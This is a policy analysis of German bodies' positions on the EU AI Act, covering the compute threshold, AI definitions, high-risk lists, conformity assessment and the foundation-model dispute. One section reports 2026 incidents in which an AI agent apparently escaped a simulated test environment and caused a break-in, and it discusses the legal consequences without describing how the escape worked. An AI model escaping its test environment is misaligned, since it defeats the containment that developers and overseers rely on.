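The laboratories' own figures also undermine the idea that a more capable model must have used more computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. These models may well still be above the European threshold, which is 10^25 operations.

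Kaplan also reports that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders evidently struggle to estimate it, so the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, depends on what companies disclose.

The threshold can miss a small, efficient model with dangerous abilities and keep an outdated large one in the upper tier. The Act partly corrects for this. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when algorithmic improvements make this necessary. When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it can consider test results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This last criterion is similar to FBKI's approach because it measures how far a model has spread in society.

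Replacing compute with a direct measure of ability is hard. OpenAI's leaders had just suggested basing limits on AI on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The threshold therefore remains useful for identifying companies that deserve a closer look. But it is a poor measure of risk, partly because, on FBKI's reasoning, it gives a menu translator and an exam grader the same score.

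### The other GI papers and the question of research

GI's press release, *AI Act: GI-Fachgremien beziehen Stellung*, refers to position papers from other groups, but searches found none of them. It is therefore unclear whether those groups shared FBKI's view.

In its announcement, FBKI gives scientists the task of investigating social mechanisms and proving their properties, but does not mention the Act's research exemptions. No other GI statement on how the Act affects research turned up, though one may well exist. Before the Commission issued its guidelines on general-purpose models, FIZ Karlsruhe, an information institute outside GI, said they should leave room for open research and innovation beyond the large technology companies.

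The exemptions may not cover some of the research that FBKI's own programme considers essential. For example, a team that wants to watch teachers and pupils use a commercial grading tool in a real school may qualify for neither exemption, because it would be testing in real-world conditions and the tool was not developed solely for research. A benchmark test on a university server would be easier to exempt.

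### When a laboratory test gets out

The incidents of summer 2026 turned the exemption for testing into a practical dispute. In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to Euronews, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all, and some think the research exemption excludes such tests from the Act.

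By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

The companies have a respectable argument based on the Act's text. The exemption for work before release does not cover real-world testing, but the Act's definition of such testing describes a deliberate trial "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". An agent's escape from a simulated environment does not obviously make the exercise such a trial. It is also unclear whether the developer already had any duties if the model was not yet on the EU market.

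The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of these models. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also doesn't protect a company that was testing a model it had already released, so the outcome may depend more on when the testing took place than on how the exemption is interpreted. Testers must still obey other EU law under the exemption, so a company that escapes the AI Act could be answerable for the break-in under other rules.

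A narrow reading of the exemption based on Article 55 would hardly affect most of GI's academic members, because the article's duties apply only to models with systemic risk. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what a well-run training job gets out of an Nvidia H100, would need about seven million hours to reach the systemic-risk threshold. Few university groups will ever have that much computing time for a single model. A narrow reading of the whole exemption would affect these members more, because the Act could then also apply to small experiments with agents that have internet access.

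## How did GI's views compare with those of other German bodies?

Most of the other German organisations that commented on the AI Act represent groups it burdens or protects (companies that make or buy AI, employees and consumers). They mostly proposed lists of amendments, whereas ExamAI studied how to test AI systems and FBKI wrote about the starting point for regulation. GI therefore stated no view on many disputed clauses, which does not imply that it agreed.

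### Which software counts as AI?

The 2021 draft counted logic-based and statistical methods as AI. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), which represents more than 400 companies and entrepreneurs that develop or apply AI, objected to this definition. In the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), it and six associations from other countries warned that almost any software could fall under the definition. They also complained that a company could escape the rules by using a technique outside the definition for a prohibited or high-risk purpose. Narrowing the definition to address the first complaint would worsen the second, because more techniques would fall outside it.

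DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the chambers of commerce, has a wider membership. Companies must belong to a chamber by law, so DIHK represents many more users of AI than makers. In *Zu dem Vorschlag der EU-Kommission für ein Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), DIHK accepted that broad rules can build trust, but it wanted the definition to distinguish systems by how independently they decide and whether they can learn. A model that stays fixed after delivery would then be classed differently from one that keeps adapting at the customer's site.

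The Bundesrat (2021), the chamber of Germany's state governments, pointed out that on a strict reading of the draft even calculating an average could count as AI. It asked the federal government to press for a definition limited to self-learning systems and for the deletion of "statistical approaches" from Annex I. The same resolution also praises the draft's broad understanding of AI, an inconsistency that presumably arose because several committees contributed to the text. The Bundesrat conceded that counting as AI has no consequences in itself, but worried that, combined with Annex III, the definition would make almost any small sorting routine high-risk once someone intended it for a listed purpose.

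The trade unions and the consumer organisations wanted to keep the broad definition. The trade union federation DGB (2021) preferred to cover as many applications as possible and then use the risk classes to narrow the scope according to a system's effects. The consumer federation vzbv argued in *Artificial intelligence needs real world regulation* (2021) that a definition restricted to machine learning would soon be out of date.

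A program that sorts job applicants by their final grade learns nothing, so it would fall outside the definition the Bundesrat wanted. It could still exclude people whose foreign certificates it converts wrongly. Waltl and Becker's personnel chatbot is a similar case, because its fault lay in its rules and not in its neural network. On this issue, ExamAI's evidence supports the position of the unions and consumer groups over that of industry, although its technical papers were neutral on Annex I.

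By 2023 the lawmakers had moved towards the wording now in the Act, but the AI companies were still unhappy. The German AI Association's *Towards the finish line* (2023) complained that the Commission, Council and Parliament had all overlooked key features of AI such as learning and reasoning, and that rule-based spreadsheets might still count as AI. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), by the digital industry association Bitkom, also asked for a focus on methods that learn from data. But it supported Parliament's version, which was close to the OECD's definition, because companies would benefit from a common international definition.

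Möller's objection to regulating by architecture would also apply to a learning-based definition, because whether a system learns concerns how it works and has little to do with where people use it.

### How long should the high-risk list be?

Bitkom wanted uses listed in Annex III to count as high-risk only if they also posed a "significant risk of harm". It preferred this test, which came from Parliament, to the Council's exemption for output that was "purely accessory" to a decision. But it rejected Parliament's plan to make providers claiming exemption under this test notify an authority and wait up to three months for an answer, and proposed making the notification voluntary.

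Bitkom used personnel software as one of its main examples. It argued that most AI used at work, such as software that matches callers with service agents who speak their language, does no harm, and that labelling all recruiting AI high-risk was inappropriate. The German AI Association went further and wanted to limit the high-risk list to areas such as critical infrastructure and access to essential services. It cited retorio, a company that trains employees with interactive videos and feared that a course on legal compliance might count as high-risk.

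ExamAI had examined seven kinds of personnel tool and expected a considerable share of them to be classed as high-risk, and it did not object. Its view differed from industry's partly because the two used different examples. Personnel management includes both tools that match languages and tools that infer personality from an applicant's video, so a single rule for the whole field will fit one of them badly. The exemption adopted in Article 6(3) separates some of these cases, which gave industry much of what it wanted.

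ZVEI (2021), which represents the electrical and electronics industry, was more concerned about products. The draft's definition of a safety component included parts whose failure endangered property. ZVEI warned that this would make predictive maintenance software high-risk, and wanted the definition to cover only danger to people. The omnibus kept property but narrowed the definition in other ways, which should remove some of the cases that worried ZVEI.

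DGB wanted a much longer high-risk list, covering all AI used for decisions about starting, carrying out or ending an employment relationship, and AI through which people interact with machines at work. Its reasoning was close to FBKI's. DGB disputed the draft's assumption that a manufacturer could foresee what its system would be used for. It said that in many companies the employer determines the purpose and supplies the data, so instructions for use would not protect employees sufficiently.

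DGB also addressed who should analyse the setting, which FBKI's announcement leaves open. It wanted a clause allowing collective agreements on AI at work, and access to the documentation for works councils. Unlike a regulator in another city, a works council knows whether staff can overrule a scheduling program in practice. But it may lack the expertise to examine the program itself, and many small companies have no works council. Bitkom opposed Parliament's version of such a clause in 2023, arguing that different national rules would undermine the single market. Article 2(11) of the adopted Act nevertheless permits laws and collective agreements more favourable to workers.

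For consumers, vzbv considered the list too short because credit scoring was the only typical consumer application on it. It wanted to add:

- insurance
- financial investment
- payment and debt collection
- access to housing
- scoring that decides whether someone can use a service

It also wanted the Commission to consider economic harm when extending the list. The Bundesrat supported parts of this, including coverage of scoring for health insurance and housing, and asked for clarification that only systems with significant harmful effects were meant. The Act now covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. In a later submission to a Commission consultation, vzbv still wanted more uses added because it thought the list missed critical systems that companies already used.

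### Who should do the checking?

Under the draft, providers of most Annex III systems would assess their own compliance, and ZVEI supported this. Its members have long experience with European product law, under which manufacturers often certify their own products. ZVEI's main concern was having to pay for certification twice. It argued that a manufacturer that builds a supplier's AI software into a machine should not need a second outside certification of the same software for the same use if the software already carries a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. Bitkom likewise wanted companies to be able to show compliance with the AI Act through the procedure that already applies to their product.

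DGB and vzbv both demanded independent assessment of high-risk systems. vzbv cited a survey in which 85% of German consumers said AI should reach the market only after independent auditors had checked its safety, while 17% thought a provider's self-assessment was enough. The survey came from the TÜV-Verband, whose members sell such audits, and the question does not mention their cost. vzbv argued more convincingly in the same paper that hidden discrimination can arise from how a provider collects, cleans and combines data, and that a provider following a standard may never notice it.

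vzbv also wanted civil society organisations to be able to demand an audit when they had reasonable grounds for suspicion, with the auditor publishing the findings. This would use outside examiners more selectively than inspecting every system before sale. A tenants' association, for instance, might notice that a landlord's software rejects an unusual number of single mothers, even if the software had passed its original assessment.

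The Bundesrat took a middle position. It wanted outside assessment to be the rule where systems, especially commercial ones, threatened serious harm or interference with fundamental rights. But it pointed out that a shortage of notified bodies under the new EU medical device rules had already hurt companies and patients. The adopted Act kept internal control for almost all of Annex III, so ZVEI prevailed on this point.

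ExamAI's work raises a problem for both camps. Waltl and Becker considered self-assessment less credible than an external audit, which supports the unions and consumers. But they and Becker's co-authors also found that nobody had adequate criteria, and without them an independent auditor can only substitute its own judgement for the provider's.

The bodies disagreed about who should write the criteria. ZVEI wanted harmonised standards and objected to the Commission issuing its own specifications, because fewer interested parties would take part. DGB called it completely unacceptable to rely on voluntary standards from private organisations for high-risk AI. It wanted elected legislators to set the requirements and leave only construction details to standards. ExamAI looked for ways to improve technical standards, so its method was closer to ZVEI's. But it also found that computer science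 cannot decide how much unfairness to tolerate, which is a good reason to keep that decision away from a standards committee, in line with DGB's position.

### Research and experiments

The Bundesrat agreed with Waltl and Becker that some requirements for high-risk systems were technically difficult and needed more research. It wanted companies, scientists and civil society to do this work together. ZVEI also noted that some requirements were still being researched. It objected to covering systems that a company develops only for its own use, because this might include experimental ones. The adopted Act's research exemptions meet part of this objection, but a company that later uses its own system in its factory still has to comply.

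The European AI Forum wanted to let start-ups set up their own regulatory sandboxes under a code of conduct, without involving an authority, and comply fully once they had found a product the market wanted. ExamAI also favoured sandboxes, but Waltl and Becker wanted participants to test systems against criteria agreed beforehand. A start-up that experiments alone may improve its product without helping others learn how to audit it.

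### The foundation-model dispute of November 2023

Parliament's text of June 2023 would have required every developer of a foundation model to reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers would also have had to address bias in their data and limit energy use. In July, Bitkom called much of this unfeasible, because developers cannot foresee the countless applications of their models. It proposed keeping the requirements for technical documentation, instructions and quality management, so that companies building on a model could meet their own obligations.

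In November the governments of Germany, France and Italy took the developers' side. According to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), their joint paper supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The Paypers' *France, Germany and Italy agree on AI regulation* explains that developers would have had to publish model cards, which are documents with information about a machine-learning model. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) describes the codes as an interim solution that the governments preferred to untested norms.

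In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (23 November 2023), the association's president, Ralf Wintergerst, backed the three governments, arguing that a model's size does not measure its risk and that strict rules would drive companies and experts abroad. This was a retreat from July, when Bitkom had wanted the Act to require a quality management system and documentation from developers.

The German AI Association (2023) replied on 30 November. It agreed with the governments that the Act should focus on applications, and it rejected a special tier for models trained with a lot of compute. But it wanted a clearly defined list of minimum duties that developers would owe to companies using their models. Without documentation, those companies could face liability for risks they could not control.

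The association had members on both sides. In its July paper, the model developer Aleph Alpha complained that Parliament was shifting responsibility to companies that could not know how customers would use their models. Super.AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract information from documents, had the opposite worry. It could never be sure that OpenAI would do what the law required, so a code of conduct without sanctions would have done little to help it.

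DIHK (2023) published its paper on 15 November, days before the press reported the joint paper, so it was not replying to the three governments. It wanted to avoid both exempting developers altogether and overregulating them. It considered the duties Parliament proposed disproportionate, but said that the G7's voluntary code should not replace binding transparency requirements for foundation models. It too thought training compute was an inadequate criterion, and feared that companies might deliberately build weaker models to stay below a threshold.

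Critics saw the joint paper as a concession to European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Verfassungsblog (2023) objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises. It also reported that AI experts had written to the German government on 28 November to warn against dropping foundation models from the Act. Lawmakers adopted binding duties and the compute threshold that all three German business associations had opposed. They kept codes in a weaker role, allowing a provider to use an approved code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties.

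According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the governments based their proposal on the idea that the risks lie in how AI systems are applied rather than in the technology. This is close to FBKI's August 2024 demand that regulators start from the social context. Möller's criticism of limiting performance or regulating by architecture would also fit well in the statements by Bitkom and the German AI Association.

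The conclusions may still differ. The governments inferred that self-regulation was enough for developers. FBKI wants researchers to prove what properties a social mechanism and its agents have, which could require developers to provide more than a model card. To show how an exam grader treats pupils who learned German late, for example, researchers would need extensive access to the model and could hardly rely on the developer's own unchecked description. But FBKI's emphasis on context could equally be a reason to ask more of schools and less of developers. FBKI published its paper after the dispute was over, so any claim about which side it would have taken is a guess.

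The table lists the main positions from 2021 to 2024. The papers by ExamAI, ZVEI, DGB, vzbv and the Bundesrat date from 2021, before foundation models became a major issue.

| Body | Definition of AI | High-risk class | Who checks | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI: ExamAI | Broad in practice | No objection in its technical papers | Better test criteria needed | No statement found |
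| GI: FBKI | No statement found | Start from social context | No statement found | Do not regulate by performance or architecture |
| German AI Association | Narrower | Shorter list | No duplicate rules for products | Focus on uses, with minimum duties for developers |
| Bitkom | Methods that learn from data | Only with significant risk | One procedure per product | Self-regulation |
| DIHK | Graded by autonomy and learning | Consider autonomy | One procedure per product | Binding transparency duties |
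| ZVEI | Narrower | Only danger to people for safety components | Provider for most of Annex III | No statement found |
| DGB | Keep broad | All decisions about employment | Third parties | No statement found |
| vzbv | Keep broad | Add consumer uses | Third parties | No statement found |
| Bundesrat | Self-learning systems | Add scoring, exclude minor risks | Third parties where serious harm threatens | No statement found |

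### Simplification and supervision

German business associations broadly welcomed the EU's omnibus, which reopened the Act. The German AI Association (2026) wanted fixed dates for the postponed duties because companies could not plan around a date that depended on a Commission decision. It also wanted those dates to move automatically if the standards were late again. The final law set a fixed date for Annex III systems.

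The association wanted more than a reduction in rules. It opposed deleting the duty to promote AI literacy but also welcomed the Commission's plan to make this voluntary for companies, two positions that are hard to reconcile. It supported letting providers process sensitive personal data to detect bias even in systems that are not high-risk, because those can also discriminate. It also wanted to stop large customers from using contracts to shift their legal duties onto small suppliers.

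A committee of the European Parliament had proposed naming AI agents in the definition of an AI system. The German AI Association had spent years asking for a narrower definition, but it now preferred to interpret the existing one broadly enough to cover systems that take action on their own. It wanted the law to regulate "the capability, not the architecture". Möller would agree about architecture, but he also opposed limits on performance and wanted to look at the setting instead.

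Bitkom (2026) welcomed the political agreement of 7 May, particularly because it spared machinery makers duplicate testing and documentation. Bitkom wanted the same solution for medical devices and radio equipment. It also asked that companies using generative AI get more time to meet the transparency duties, since guidance would appear only shortly before those duties applied.

German bodies had complained about the rules for medical devices from the start. In 2021 DIHK warned that manufacturers already subject to EU product rules for medical software might now face contradictory assessments. The Bundesrat wanted to spare them duplicate documentation and feared that classing almost all software-based medical products as high-risk would hold back innovation. In 2023 the German AI Association described a similar overlap in robotics. Alexander Thamm GmbH was developing a sensor system to help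 robots in warehouses and nursing homes detect people, and expected to be assessed under both machinery law and the AI Act.

ExamAI's findings complicate this argument, at least for machines. One assessment is cheaper than two, but it could miss the faults that the AI Act was supposed to catch if it relies on the machinery standards that Becker and colleagues found unsuited to learning systems. Removing the duplication is therefore safe only if product law gains suitable tests for AI.

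No GI position on the omnibus or on Germany's implementing law has come to light, though one of its sections may have published one.

In 2021, DGB proposed new agencies to supervise AI at work in Germany. They would combine technical knowledge with expertise in data protection, occupational safety and discrimination, and involve employers and unions. The government's bill instead gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which has long experience of regulating markets but less of the workplace. vzbv (2024) urged the German legislature to use its freedom under the Act to protect consumers when setting up the supervisory system. The German AI Association was more worried about differences between countries, and wanted the EU's AI Office to issue an opinion within a fixed period whenever national authorities interpreted the same rule differently.
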